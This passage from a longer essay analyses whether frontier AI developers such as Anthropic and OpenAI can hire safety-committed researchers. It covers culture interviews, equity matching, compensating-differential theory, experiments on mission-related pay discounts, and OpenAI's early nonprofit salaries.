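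*Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes Anthropic's culture interview. The interviewer may come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical round. Candidates discuss an ethical dilemma from their own working lives, and the interviewer keeps asking what they thought and why they chose as they did. Well-argued criticism of Anthropic counts in a candidate's favour. A candidate who worries only about superficial product flaws, and not about larger risks from AI, is unlikely to pass.

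Asking applicants whether they would accept their stock going to zero is a poor filter on its own, because they own no Anthropic shares yet and lose nothing by saying yes. The question may even favour fluent liars over candid applicants who would dislike the loss but accept it. One writer on Blind reported answering honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Repeated questions about a real dilemma are harder to prepare for, because a candidate who invents a story has to keep it consistent throughout, and one who only recites the company's views will struggle to criticise the company intelligently.

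Candidates prepare for the interviews, and *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some pay more than $4,000 for private coaching. The coaching includes mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies, so much of it is probably for the technical rounds. Applicants hardly need a coach for the stock question, since Axios, TIME and users of Blind have all published it.

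A candidate could honestly say she would let her Anthropic shares become worthless for the sake of safety, yet still be happy to work for Google DeepMind if Anthropic closed. Her answer would show how she weighs money against caution, but not which employers she would reject. Anthropic does not seem to be looking specifically for people who would refuse to work for rival labs. Amodei said in 2024 that he thought of it less as an AI safety company than as one focused on public benefit, and that he wanted staff with varied views who shared a commitment to that purpose.

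The question is also awkward given the change to Anthropic's safety policy, because interviewers were asking applicants to accept a sacrifice that the company was no longer bound to make. An applicant committed to the mission could reasonably have asked the interviewer about this, and if Huxiu's account is right, asking might have helped her chances.

### Matching employees' donations

Anthropic also attracts public-spirited staff by matching the equity they give to charity, a method that does not depend on what they say about themselves. In TIME's 2024 interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog*, Amodei said employees could donate up to 25 percent of their equity and Anthropic would match the gift. In July 2025 the careers page still offered a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of an employee's equity grant, though the match had become worth far more as the shares rose.

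Suppose Anthropic offers two engineers $1 million each in equity, and a rival offers them $1.1 million. One engineer plans to give $250,000 to charity. Anthropic's match would turn this into $500,000, so if she values a dollar to the charity as much as a dollar of her own, the grant is worth $1.25 million to her and she chooses Anthropic. The other engineer does not plan to donate and takes the rival's offer. The match separates the two without Anthropic having to ask about their plans, and the second engineer would gain nothing by pretending to be generous. This is what Amodei meant when he said that Anthropic's stock grants "look like a better deal" to people who value public benefit.

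But the match separates donors from non-donors only while the rival's offer is worth more to someone who donates nothing. If Anthropic's shares triple in value, the grant is worth $3 million, and both engineers choose Anthropic. Amodei acknowledged that the programme does not prevent people from having financial incentives, though he thought it helped to set the tone. Generosity is also no better a sign of willingness to refuse than a good answer to the stock question. A donor might be equally happy to earn the money at Google DeepMind.

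### Why selection weakens as pay and headcount rise

As a job becomes more lucrative, more people apply for the money alone. Suppose a developer has 200 technically able applicants, of whom 100 are committed to its safety mission and 100 only want the money. Its culture interview passes 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, so 90 of the 120 people admitted, or three-quarters, are committed. Then the developer's stock price soars, and 900 people apply for the money instead of 100. The interview is as accurate as before, but it now admits 270 of them alongside the same 90 committed people, who make up only a quarter of the intake.

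Higher pay also makes faking more worthwhile. Aline Lerner, who founded the interview-preparation company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a candidate's salary by $200,000. With a raise of that size, $4,000 of coaching pays for itself within a year if it improves the chance of getting the job by two percentage points. If the extra pay were $2 million, a fifth of a percentage point would be enough. If such coaching doubled the pass rate of the money-seekers in the example, from 30 to 60 percent, 540 of them would pass the interview, and only one recruit in seven would be committed.

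The number of people applying to Anthropic is unknown, but demand for its jobs has clearly surged. Huxiu reported that when a human-resources worker in London announced in February 2026 that she had joined, she received more than 1,000 connection requests on LinkedIn and over 200 messages, and had to ask job-seekers to stop calling her mobile phone. After the stock market listing in November, Fore put the average employee's stake at more than $40 million. Early staff pull that average up, and a new recruit would receive far less, but a figure like that draws applicants.

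A company with more applicants can be more selective. With a fixed headcount, Anthropic could have raised the standard in its culture interview and accepted only the most convincing candidates, but it was growing quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported 2,500 employees in June (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, 2026) and 3,500 by October (*Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*), and Fore reported 5,300 after the listing. Some of these press figures were probably out of date when they appeared, but the growth was rapid even allowing for that.

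Fast growth also changes who conducts the interviews. Meyer says employees may conduct culture interviews after 30 days at the company, once they have completed training. If headcount doubles within a year, recent recruits may judge many of the applicants, and any loosening of standards in one year's hiring could carry over into the next.

A second-hand account in Axios suggests that Amodei shares the worry about recruits' motives, but his public remarks have been more confident. On a podcast in February 2026, he said that Anthropic had done an extraordinarily good job of making people feel the mission and trust one another's motives. He also said that he spends a third or perhaps 40 percent of his time on the company's culture, which suggests that he doesn't rely on hiring alone to maintain it. Shortly before the listing, he said that he preferred people with small egos who worked well in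 teams and cared about the public benefit, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026). Such remarks may discourage a few applicants, but anyone who wants the money can ignore them.

Selection for motives can weaken across the company without weakening among its frontier researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic had more than 500 open roles, of which just over 60, or about 12 percent, were in AI research and engineering, according to Fore. About 90 were in sales and 47 in security. The research share is approximate, because one advertisement can lead to several hires, companies often approach senior researchers directly, and some engineers in other categories may build training infrastructure. Even so, most of the new jobs were probably outside frontier research. A salesperson who joined for the shares may change the atmosphere in the office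 but doesn't add to capabilities research or take a research post from a refuser. Anthropic could still be much more selective about motives when filling research posts, if it was willing to turn away excellent researchers who had come for the money.

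## Why a mission can lower pay, and why the discount may not show

A researcher who cares about Anthropic's mission would probably work there for less than Google DeepMind would pay her. She may not actually earn less, though, because her pay also depends on how many people Anthropic has to hire and how much it knows about each of them.

### What a committed researcher would accept

A person accepts a job if the pay, plus the money value they place on the employer's mission, is at least what their best alternative is worth to them. With w for pay, m for the value of the mission and A for the alternative, the condition is:

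w + m ≥ A

The lowest pay that satisfies the rule, A − m, is the person's reservation wage. In *Non-Wage Amenities*, a survey of research on what workers value besides pay, Mas (2025) applies a rule of the same form to any job feature that some people like more than others. His examples include having friends at work and a company culture rooted in its founding principles.

Suppose a researcher's best rival offer for similar work is $1 million a year, and she would give up $100,000 a year to work on Anthropic's mission instead. Her reservation wage at Anthropic, the lowest salary she would accept, is $900,000. If Anthropic pays her exactly that, her mission discount is $100,000, the difference between the rival offer and her salary.

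A refuser may value Anthropic's mission at the same $100,000 but would not work for the rival at any realistic salary, so the rival's $1 million offer doesn't affect his decision. His best alternative is a job outside frontier development, say at a software company for $600,000. His reservation wage at Anthropic is therefore $500,000, half the rival's offer. His possible discount is five times hers, although they care equally about Anthropic's mission, and the extra $400,000 comes entirely from his objection to the rival.

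But refusers do not always accept low pay. If a trading firm offered the same man $1.5 million, he would want $1.4 million from Anthropic, which is more than the rival lab pays. A refuser may also have misgivings about Anthropic itself. Then m is negative, and he wants extra pay to join. And a professor earning $200,000 who values her academic freedom may need far more than that to leave.

### Rosen on pay and pleasant work

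Economists call the pay gap that makes up for a job's good or bad features a compensating differential. Mas traces the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that wages vary with how hard, dirty or dishonourable the work is. Sherwin Rosen gave the theory its modern form. In *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* (1996), he uses it to explain both which workers end up in which jobs and what those jobs pay.

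*Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015) works through Rosen's simplest case, in which equally productive workers choose between clean jobs and dirty ones. Each worker takes a dirty job only if it pays enough extra to make up for the dirt, and that amount varies from worker to worker. Some employers can also clean up their workplaces more cheaply than others. The pay gap adjusts until the number of people willing to do dirty work equals the number of dirty jobs.

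If the pay gap settles at $10,000, that is the least extra pay the marginal worker, who is only just willing to take a dirty job, would accept. Another worker in the same job might have done it for an extra $2,000. She receives $8,000 more than she needed, which economists call a rent. The gap therefore reflects only the marginal worker's preferences.

If many researchers want to work for a safety-focused developer that has only a few posts, it can fill them all with strongly committed people and pay well below the market rate. As it adds posts, it has to recruit people who care less about the mission, and the discount shrinks. Rivals can also shrink the discount by adopting the developer's practices, as Amodei said they did when his recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic.

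### Besley and Ghatak on motivated workers

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) added effort to this account. In their model, an employer cannot observe how hard someone works, so it pays a bonus if the project succeeds. A worker who cares about the mission also gets personal satisfaction from success. The two rewards are perfect substitutes, so the worker's effort depends only on their sum.

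Suppose an employer would have to offer a $400,000 bonus for a successful project to attract someone who cares only about money. Someone who values the project's success itself at $100,000 will accept a $300,000 bonus and work just as hard. The mission therefore saves the employer $100,000 each time a project succeeds. If the worker has poor alternatives and cares about success more than the employer does, the employer does best by offering no bonus.

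Besley and Ghatak also show that a motivated worker's pay depends on where else they could work. When jobs at profit-seeking companies are plentiful, the worker's alternative is one of those jobs, and if those companies become productive enough, mission-driven employers have to pay more too. When such jobs are scarce, the alternative is unemployment, and pay at profit-seeking companies stops affecting pay at mission-driven ones. Refusers are in a similar position even in a booming market, because they have ruled out jobs at rivals themselves. If Meta and OpenAI bid the going rate up from $1 million to $3 million, a refuser whose alternative is a $600,000 software job will still join Anthropic for $500,000. Competition for talent has therefore made the potential savings from hiring refusers much larger than they were when OpenAI began.

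The value of a mission also depends on whether workers expect it to last. Besley and Ghatak note that an employer who might later divert the mission will struggle to recruit motivated people, and they suggest a board of trustees as one safeguard. Anthropic's trust might reassure recruits. The company's decision to drop the promise to pause development would have had the opposite effect on anyone who valued that promise.

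Two of the model's assumptions make a discount easier to see than it would be at a frontier developer. Employers in the model know exactly how motivated each worker is, and there are as many motivated workers as mission-driven employers, so no employer has to hire someone indifferent to its mission. A company that grows from dozens of researchers to hundreds may have to hire such people constantly.

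### Eighty posts or three hundred

Suppose 100 refusers would each join a safety-focused developer for $0.5 million a year, while everyone else with the necessary skills wants $1 million, the going rate at its rivals. The developer pays everyone in the same kind of job the same amount. If it has 80 positions, it can offer $0.5 million and fill them all with refusers. Its payroll is then $40 million, half what a rival would pay for the same number of people, and comparing the two companies' salaries will reveal the discount.

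If the developer needs 300 people, it still has 200 posts to fill after hiring all hundred refusers. The next person wants $1 million, so with a single pay scale the developer must pay everyone $1 million, for a payroll of $300 million. The last person an employer must attract to fill its posts is the marginal hire, and that person's reservation wage sets the common pay scale. The marginal hire is now someone who would be just as happy at a rival, rather than a refuser as when the developer had 80 posts.

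The discount has disappeared, though the refusers are as attached to the company as before. Each would still work there for $0.5 million and would still leave frontier development if the company closed. Together they receive $50 million a year more than was needed to recruit them. The larger company may also add more to the frontier, since it can employ all 100 refusers instead of 80. In practice it might employ fewer of them, because an offer of $1 million attracts many other applicants and the company has to identify the refusers among them.

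Hiring one person beyond the hundred refusers moves everyone to the higher pay scale and raises payroll from $50 million to $101 million, an increase of $51 million. If the developer hires 200 extra people, the average added cost falls to $1.25 million each. A developer that wanted only a few more people would do better to stay small or to hire them on separate terms. Mas describes hospitals that use similar arrangements for travel nurses, who tend to earn more than staff nurses but lack the same benefits and job protection. A frontier developer that needs hundreds of researchers is more likely to accept the higher scale.

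Real reservation wages would not divide neatly into two groups. If another hundred people would take $0.8 million, a company with 200 posts would pay $0.8 million, and the discount would shrink gradually as the company grew. The relevant size is the number of posts on the same pay scale, not the company's total headcount, so Anthropic can hire a thousand salespeople at market rates without having to raise its pretraining researchers' pay.

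### Whether companies can pay each person differently

The discount vanishes in this example only because the developer has a single pay scale. If it knew the lowest pay each worker would accept and could pay that amount, it would give the refusers $0.5 million and the others $1 million, and save $50 million a year. Berger et al. assume that firms can see how much each worker likes the job and set pay accordingly, while Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2022), in *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials, and Rent Sharing in the US Labor Market*, assume that they cannot.

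Lamadon and colleagues estimate from American tax records for 2001 to 2015 that the average worker would give up 13 percent of annual earnings, about $5,400, to stay with their current employer. The estimate includes everything people like about their jobs, such as a short commute, so it is weak evidence about missions. But it suggests that employers could often pay ordinary workers less without losing them if they knew those workers' preferences.

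Evidence from technology hiring supports the same conclusion. *Bidding for Talent* (Roussille and Scuderi, 2026) studies Hired.com, a recruitment site where companies approach candidates with a proposed salary and the candidates decide whether to interview. The average candidate was a software engineer in San Francisco with 11 years of experience who expected about $139,000. The site records every approach, so the researchers could see which companies candidates turned down as well as which they chose.

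They found that candidates disagreed substantially about which companies were attractive, and that candidates' profiles partly predicted these differences. Companies could therefore have offered less to the people likely to be keenest on them. But the data were more consistent with companies ignoring the differences and making similar offers to equally productive candidates. If companies had exploited the differences, the gap between pay and the value of a candidate's work would have been 3 percentage points of that value larger for the keenest candidates than for the least keen.

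A single pay scale is therefore a reasonable assumption for ordinary engineers, but less so for stars. Companies on Hired.com proposed a salary before meeting the candidate, whereas a chief executive who spends weeks recruiting a researcher may learn a lot about what that person would accept. Privately negotiated packages could still include a mission discount after the standard pay scale no longer does.

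Setting pay individually would also make it harder to find out who is committed. Under a single pay scale, an applicant to Anthropic has reason to exaggerate her devotion in the culture interview, since seeming devoted may get her the job and cannot lower her salary. If Anthropic used the interview to set pay, a sincere applicant would have reason to hide how much she cared.

A developer may have another reason not to take the full discount. Mas points out that an employer that cuts pay loses its most productive workers first, because they have the best alternatives. Suppose two refusers both value Anthropic's mission at $100,000, but one could earn $600,000 outside frontier development and the other, a much better researcher, could earn $1.2 million. A salary of $500,000 would attract only the weaker researcher. A company that wants the best committed researchers may have to pay far more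 than the minimum most of them would accept.

### What equal pay can show

One participant in an online discussion argued that most of Anthropic's staff must care relatively little about safety, because Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to pay about the same. Assuming that the two companies' employees were about equally skilled, the participant reasoned, Anthropic had apparently been unable to use its safety focus to hold wages down. The participant also expected many Anthropic employees to threaten to leave if the company's leaders knowingly reduced the value of its shares, for example by slowing development for the sake of safety.

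This does not follow, as the example with 300 posts shows. Equal pay indicates that the marginal hire would not accept less, but the marginal hire may be unlike most of the staff. Suppose 200 of the 300 were refusers who would work for $0.5 million. The developer would still have to pay everyone $1 million to fill the other 100 posts, so its pay would match its rivals' even though two-thirds of its researchers would refuse to work for them.

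Equal pay is still some evidence that a substantial number of employees needed the market rate, because a company would not raise everyone's pay to hire one or two recruits. With 200 refusers, filling the last 100 posts raises the payroll from $100 million to $300 million, or $2 million for each additional person. The developer would do this only if it thought those people were worth that much. With 290 refusers, the last ten would cost $15.5 million each, and the developer would probably leave those posts empty. But equal pay cannot establish that most employees needed the market rate, especially in an industry that pays tens of millions for stars.

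Replies in the discussion suggested two forces that might push Anthropic's pay back up. One was that Anthropic recruits from a smaller pool, because it wants people who are concerned about safety, and might have to pay a premium to get them. This premium could offset the discount those people would accept, though it would be a strange coincidence if the two cancelled out exactly.

When a company runs out of applicants committed to its mission and starts to hire other people, it has to match what those people could earn at its rivals, so its pay equals the market rate. Anthropic would pay above that rate only if it required commitment for every post and had to lure the last few committed people away from something like a trading firm.

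The other suggestion was that committed employees are more motivated, which makes them more valuable and might raise their pay. One participant thought that people at this level were all highly motivated anyway. Another replied that much of a software engineer's contribution is hard to measure, so caring about the mission could make a real difference. Besley and Ghatak's model gives a reason to doubt that this motivation would raise pay. If a researcher works harder only because she believes in Anthropic's mission, she would not put in the extra effort at OpenAI, so OpenAI has no reason to bid for it. Because she is already motivated, Anthropic can also offer her a smaller bonus.

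In another reply, a participant said that SpaceX employees put up with bad working conditions because they believe in the company's mission. A company can benefit from its employees' commitment without paying them less, for instance if they work longer hours for the same salary, so two companies with identical pay may get quite different amounts of work.

The comparison also assumes equal skill. If Anthropic pays $1 million to researchers who could earn $1.3 million at OpenAI, and OpenAI pays $1 million to researchers who could earn no more elsewhere, average pay is the same even though each Anthropic researcher gives up $300,000. Differences in skill have confused research on compensating differentials for decades. Williams quotes a 1980 review by the economist Charles Brown, which found clear support for the theory in some studies but also "an uncomfortable number of exceptions". Many of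 those studies had failed to measure important abilities. Lavetti (2023) concludes in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* that later methods reduced this bias but exposed other biases.

OpenAI is also a poor benchmark for measuring Anthropic's mission discount, because it has its own mission of benefiting humanity. Comparing the two companies' salaries can show only the difference between their discounts. If employees at both accept $100,000 less because they believe in their employer's mission, the companies will pay the same and the comparison will show neither discount.

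The prediction about the shares could be correct without supporting the conclusion about refusers. If pay in the 300-person company fell from $1 million to $0.5 million, the 200 people who wanted the market rate would leave and the 100 refusers would stay. So a company can have a large, angry faction that cares about money and still employ 100 people whom no rival could have hired.

### Why low pay is not proof either

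Suppose 100 researchers like a safety-focused developer enough to work there for $0.9 million instead of $1 million elsewhere, but none would refuse to work for its rivals. With 80 posts to fill, the developer can pay $0.9 million, a mission discount of 10 percent. If it closed, all 80 employees would go to its rivals, so frontier AI work would lose no researchers.

The discount might not come from the mission, since researchers also accept lower pay for things like computing power. Pay also need not compensate for a job's good and bad features at all when workers and employers have trouble finding each other, as *The Pricing of Job Characteristics When Markets Do Not Clear* (Lang and Majumdar, 2003) shows. According to Mas, studies consistently find that employers that pay well tend to offer better conditions, partly because profitable companies share some of their gains with staff. A thriving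 safety-focused developer could therefore pay more than its rivals and still employ people who would have accepted much less.

So neither equal pay nor low pay shows whether refusers exist. Pay is most informative about commitment when a developer has only a few posts to fill, because it can then hire just the people who care most. A discount is therefore more likely to be visible at OpenAI in its early days as a small nonprofit than at Anthropic after years of rapid hiring.

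## Experiments on what workers give up for an employer's purpose

Because pay gaps between companies are poor evidence of a mission discount, economists have tried to observe it more directly. One method is to compare several job offers made to the same person. Another is to tell some job-seekers about an employer's good works, tell others nothing about them, and see which group asks for less pay. These studies looked at biologists, online freelancers and Swedish employees, who were paid far less than frontier developers offer.

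### Why average pay misleads

Suppose two biologists each have offers from two companies, one that lets its scientists publish their research and one that doesn't. The stronger biologist is offered $120,000 by the first company and $130,000 by the second, and the weaker one is offered $90,000 and $100,000. Each would earn $10,000 less at the company that allows publishing. But if the stronger biologist chooses that company and the weaker one chooses the other, their salaries are $120,000 and $100,000, and anyone comparing the two payrolls would wrongly conclude that scientists earn $20,000 extra where they can publish.

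Comparing the payrolls is misleading because the two companies employed people of different ability. Differences in ability can also cause the opposite error. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, points out that if less productive people tend to choose nonprofits, low pay there may reflect their productivity rather than a sacrifice. Studies comparing pay at nonprofits and ordinary companies have had mixed results, probably for reasons like this.

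Comparing each biologist's own two offers gives the right answer, $10,000, in both cases. Employers' opinion of her ability should affect both offers, so it drops out of the difference between them. Economic research on postdoctoral biologists, many of whom receive several offers before accepting a job, used this method and found that jobs with more scope for science paid less. The same was true among jobs outside universities alone. The finding depended critically on comparing each scientist's offers with one another.

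The biologists may have accepted lower pay out of self-interest rather than for a moral purpose, because publishing builds a scientist's reputation, which may raise her later salary. An AI researcher who takes a lower offer in order to publish might have the same motive.

### Pay in Sweden's greener industries

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, looked across a whole economy for lower pay in more sustainable industries. They used Swedish records of private-sector pay from 2001 to 2017, and asked 300 people in an online survey to rate 95 industries for environmental sustainability. Education, recycling and research were in the top fifth, while oil extraction, coal mining and plastics were at the bottom. The main analysis covers only men, because the Swedish military had tested their reasoning and personality at enlistment, providing an unusually good measure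 of ability.

On average, men in the top fifth of industries earned only about 4 percent less than other men. But they were better qualified: 38 percent had a university degree, compared with 12 percent of other men, and they had higher test scores. When Krueger and colleagues compared men with similar skills in the same occupation, year and municipality, the gap grew to 8.4 percent.

Krueger and colleagues also followed individual men who moved between the greener industries and the rest, and found that they earned about 5 percent less when they worked in a greener industry. Among men who stayed in one type of industry throughout, the gap was nearly 10 percent, although this figure could only come from comparing different people. The researchers suggest that the men who never moved may have had stronger preferences. If so, following individuals is less informative for the argument about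 AI researchers. It accounts for differences in ability, but it leaves out people who would never take a job on the other side, including refusers.

Easier working conditions do not seem to explain the pay gap. Full-time staff in greener industries were less likely than others to work under 40 hours a week. Their pay rose somewhat faster, but after more than ten years with the same employer they still earned roughly 4 percent less.

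Other differences between industries, such as those between a school and an oil company, are harder to rule out. About 81 percent of the men in greener industries worked in an industry that survey respondents rated highly for job security, compared with 12 percent of other men. For work-life balance, the figures were 72 and 11 percent. The pay gap remains after statistical adjustment for these ratings, but greenness overlaps so heavily with job security and work-life balance that only a few industries can be used to separate their effects. Oil companies may also pay well because they are profitable.

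Comparisons within an industry avoid much of this problem, and they give smaller estimates. Staff at the company with the best environmental rating in its industry earned about 4 percent less than staff at its competitors. When the researchers followed the same workers over time, the difference was 1.6 percent. These estimates are probably the better guide to frontier developers, because those companies compete in a single industry.

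### What freelancers asked for

Experiments can better isolate the effect of an employer's purpose, because researchers randomly choose which workers learn about it. Burbano ran two such experiments on online job sites, with workers who did not know they were in a study.

In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do very short tasks for very small sums. Of the 434 American workers in the final sample, 342 read about the company's donations to charity and 92 did not. All of them then stated which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. The company picked a payment at random and gave the job only to those who had said they would accept that amount. This gave workers a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would work for 12 cents but claimed to need 20 could not raise the payment and would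 miss out on the job if the payment turned out to be 15.

Workers who had read about the donations wanted 14.0 cents on average, about 11 percent less than the 15.8 cents wanted by workers who had not. The evidence for an average discount is fairly weak, because a gap this large would appear by chance a little more than one time in twenty if the message made no difference.

In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44 percent below the other applicants' average of $131. This was by far the largest discount in these studies.

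It is also one of the least reliable. Only 79 people applied, and a few very high bids from people who hadn't seen the message account for much of the difference. When Burbano left out the highest and lowest 2 percent of bids and adjusted for applicants' characteristics, the difference fell from $58 to $33. The message also promised excellent service to customers and asked applicants to "support us in our efforts", which some may have taken as a hint to bid low. By chance, more of the people who saw the message lived in Asia and fewer in the United States, though adjusting for this did not remove the effect.

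A discount of this kind may have little to do with purpose. In a survey after the first experiment, workers who thought the donations showed that the company would treat its staff well tended to have asked for less pay. Whether the donations made them feel good had no clear connection with the pay they asked for once Burbano controlled for their other views. On a site where strangers hire strangers, a charitable employer may seem more likely to pay them. The survey results are only correlations, but they suggest that even an entirely selfish worker might accept less from a company that appears decent. An AI researcher could likewise choose Anthropic because she expects a company that talks about responsibility to be a better employer, without caring much about AI risk.

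### Who applies, and how well they work

A purpose can help an employer even if nobody takes a pay cut, by attracting more or better applicants. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tested this by setting up a real data-services company and advertising jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied. The researchers randomly offered each of them $11 or $15 an hour, and half of the emails at each wage included four sentences explaining that some of the company's clients were nonprofits working for good causes, such as access to education for poor children, and that it charged those clients only what the work cost.

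The four sentences raised the number of people who applied by about 24 percent. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 increased it by about 32 percent. If applications rise steadily with pay, the message was worth about as much to the company as an extra $3 an hour. That is a large effect for a short description of other people's good works, although applying in reply to an email is a much smaller commitment than taking a job.

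This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the argument's claim that a mission brings in people who would otherwise stay away. But the extra applicants had already answered an advertisement for data-entry work, and many would presumably have done similar work for another company, so most were probably not refusers in the argument's sense.

The company then hired about 170 applicants to describe photographs of streets for up to ten days. All of them saw a reminder of the good cause on alternate days, whichever email they had received. This let the researchers separate the email's effect on who applied from the reminder's effect on people already working. People who had received the charitable email were about 15 percent faster and 4 percent more accurate. On days with a reminder, workers took about 24 percent less time over each photograph, with almost no loss of accuracy, and spent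 less paid time idle between photographs.

These results support the prediction in Besley and Ghatak's model that workers who care about a mission need less financial incentive to work hard. But in a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* found that 24 percent more of them shirked their main duties when the employer introduced a socially responsible programme. It attributes this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they are doing good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. A researcher who believes that joining a safety-focused developer is itself a contribution could be prone to this too. So an employer cannot assume that commitment to its purpose will always lead to better work, and a discount on salaries may be worth less than it appears.

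### Whether the ablest workers give up more

The argument is mainly about top researchers, so the average discount matters less than the discount among the most capable people. In Burbano's first experiment, the best workers, those with a perfect record of approved work, responded most. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than the others, but only about 1 cent more after reading about the donations. Burbano also cites earlier research in which more qualified scientists were willing to give up more pay than their colleagues for the right to publish.

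Similarly, Hedblom and colleagues found that the applicants their email attracted were faster and more accurate, and placed a slightly higher value on their time, perhaps because they had better alternatives. The higher wage also attracted more accurate workers, and the wage and the message together improved the quality of recruits by more than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that a mission may help a frontier developer's recruiting most when combined with high pay.

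Other results are less encouraging. In Burbano's second experiment, better-qualified freelancers did not respond to the message significantly more than others, though the sample was too small to detect anything less than a very large difference. In the first experiment, the estimate for top performers relies on a comparison group of only 79 people with known records, most of which were not perfect.

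The Swedish evidence is mixed on whether highly skilled or highly paid workers give up more pay. An early draft of *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu 2021) reported a larger gap among highly skilled workers, and a later summary of the research (Krueger, Metzger and Wu 2025) still listed high cognitive ability among the traits that went with lower pay. The main text of the 2026 version no longer includes that comparison. It reports that the gap shrinks as earnings rise, from 16.3 percent at the 5th percentile of pay to 3.3 percent at the 95th. The gap for executives was 12.3 percent, almost the same as for receptionists. IT specialists had the smallest gap of the six occupations examined separately, at 9.8 percent.

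So being good at a job and being very highly paid may have different effects. The experiments measured skill at simple, repetitive tasks, where the best worker earns only a little more than the rest. The shrinking gap among high earners is probably more relevant to AI researchers with very large offers, and it suggests they would give up a smaller share of their pay than ordinary workers do.

A smaller share of pay can still be the same amount of money. If a Swede near the top of the distribution earned five times as much as one near the bottom, a 3.3 percent gap at the top would be about the same sum as a 16.3 percent gap at the bottom. The actual ratio may not be far from five, since men at the 90th percentile earned more than three times as much as men at the 10th. The figures would then be consistent with workers giving up a roughly fixed sum for a greener employer, whatever they earned.

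### From small sums to millions

Whether people give up a fixed sum or a share of their pay matters little when everyone earns about the same, but it matters a great deal at a frontier developer. Suppose someone with a rival offer of $100,000 would accept $92,000 to work for a purpose she believes in. If the rival offered $2 million, whether she would give up $8,000, 8 percent or some other amount would depend on how much she values extra money once she is rich.

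| If her pay doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Discount on $100,000 | Discount on $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| As much as before | $8,000 (8%) | $8,000 (0.4%) |
| Half as much | $8,000 (8%) | $160,000 (8%) |
| A quarter as much | $8,000 (8%) | $1.27 million (63%) |

In the first row, the mission is worth a fixed $8,000 to her, whatever she earns. In the second, each extra dollar matters less as she gets richer, so an equal sacrifice takes more dollars, and the discount stays at 8 percent. In the third, the value of an extra dollar falls so quickly that she would accept $730,000 instead of $2 million. All three fit her behaviour at $100,000 equally well, so no experiment with ordinary workers can show which one applies to a star.

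The Swedish results lean towards the first row. The gap was also largest among the poorest fifth of workers, at 9.3 percent, and smaller among wealthier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if only the rich accepted lower pay for their principles. But the pattern by wealth disappeared when individuals were followed over time, and even well-paid Swedish employees have far less money than they could use. A researcher who already has $50 million could plausibly be in the third row.

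The purposes also differ in scale. Burbano's workers learned that a company gave some of its profit to charity, and the Swedes worked in industries with cleaner reputations. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that one company is much more likely than the others to prevent it, has a far stronger reason to accept lower pay. Krueger and colleagues report that in Sweden, teachers earn roughly 30 percent less than comparable workers and social workers roughly 20 percent less. People commonly think of both jobs as missions, so these larger gaps might be a closer parallel, though the jobs differ from others in so many ways that purpose is unlikely to explain the whole difference in pay.

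Workers who would refuse to join a rival could also accept pay discounts far larger than these estimates, since their alternative is a job outside frontier development. Experiments on people who merely prefer a charitable employer do not measure how large those discounts would be.

Equity also makes it hard to measure how much pay a researcher gives up for a mission. Suppose a safety-focused developer offers her $500,000 a year in cash plus private shares, and a rival offers $2 million a year in cash. If investors would pay $1.2 million for each year's shares, she appears to give up $300,000 by choosing the safety-focused developer. But someone who believes in a company's mission may well believe in its prospects too. If she expects the shares to be worth $1.8 million, she thinks she is gaining $300,000. If she worries that she may never be able to sell them and values them at only $600,000,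 she is knowingly giving up $900,000.

Comparing the job offers one person receives, such as those Ilya Sutskever weighed before joining OpenAI, controls for ability but not for what people expect shares to be worth. The method works best when an employer pays mostly in cash, as a nonprofit with no shares to give must.

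## OpenAI's pay as a nonprofit

OpenAI began recruiting in 2015 with no shares of its own to offer, and as a nonprofit it had to disclose the pay of its highest-paid staff. Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman later made public emails in which the founders compared their offers with rivals'. The disclosures and emails provide the clearest public case of researchers taking less money to join a developer with a mission, though the amounts they gave up varied widely.

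### Altman's plan for pay

Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Musk on 25 May 2015, in a message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought they could recruit many of the 50 or so best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Even this first plan relied on pay as well as the mission to attract people.

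In June, Altman proposed paying researchers a competitive salary plus shares from Y Combinator (YC), the start-up investor he then ran. He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest, because the researchers could become rich without their wealth depending on what they built. In November, Musk objected that combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary made people's incentives less clear.

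By then Greg Brockman, a co-founder who became chief technology officer, was sending out offer letters with a salary of $175,000 and, separately, 0.25 percent of each batch of YC start-ups during the recruit's time there. A draft of the public announcement, from 8 December, said that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". This warning might have put off people who mainly wanted money, but the published version left it out and said the work was difficult.

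On 11 December, hours before the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind, the AI developer Google had bought the year before, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He believed the mission motivated them all, but he wanted to show them that OpenAI would look after them. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever, the most sought-after recruit, had firmly agreed to join, and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

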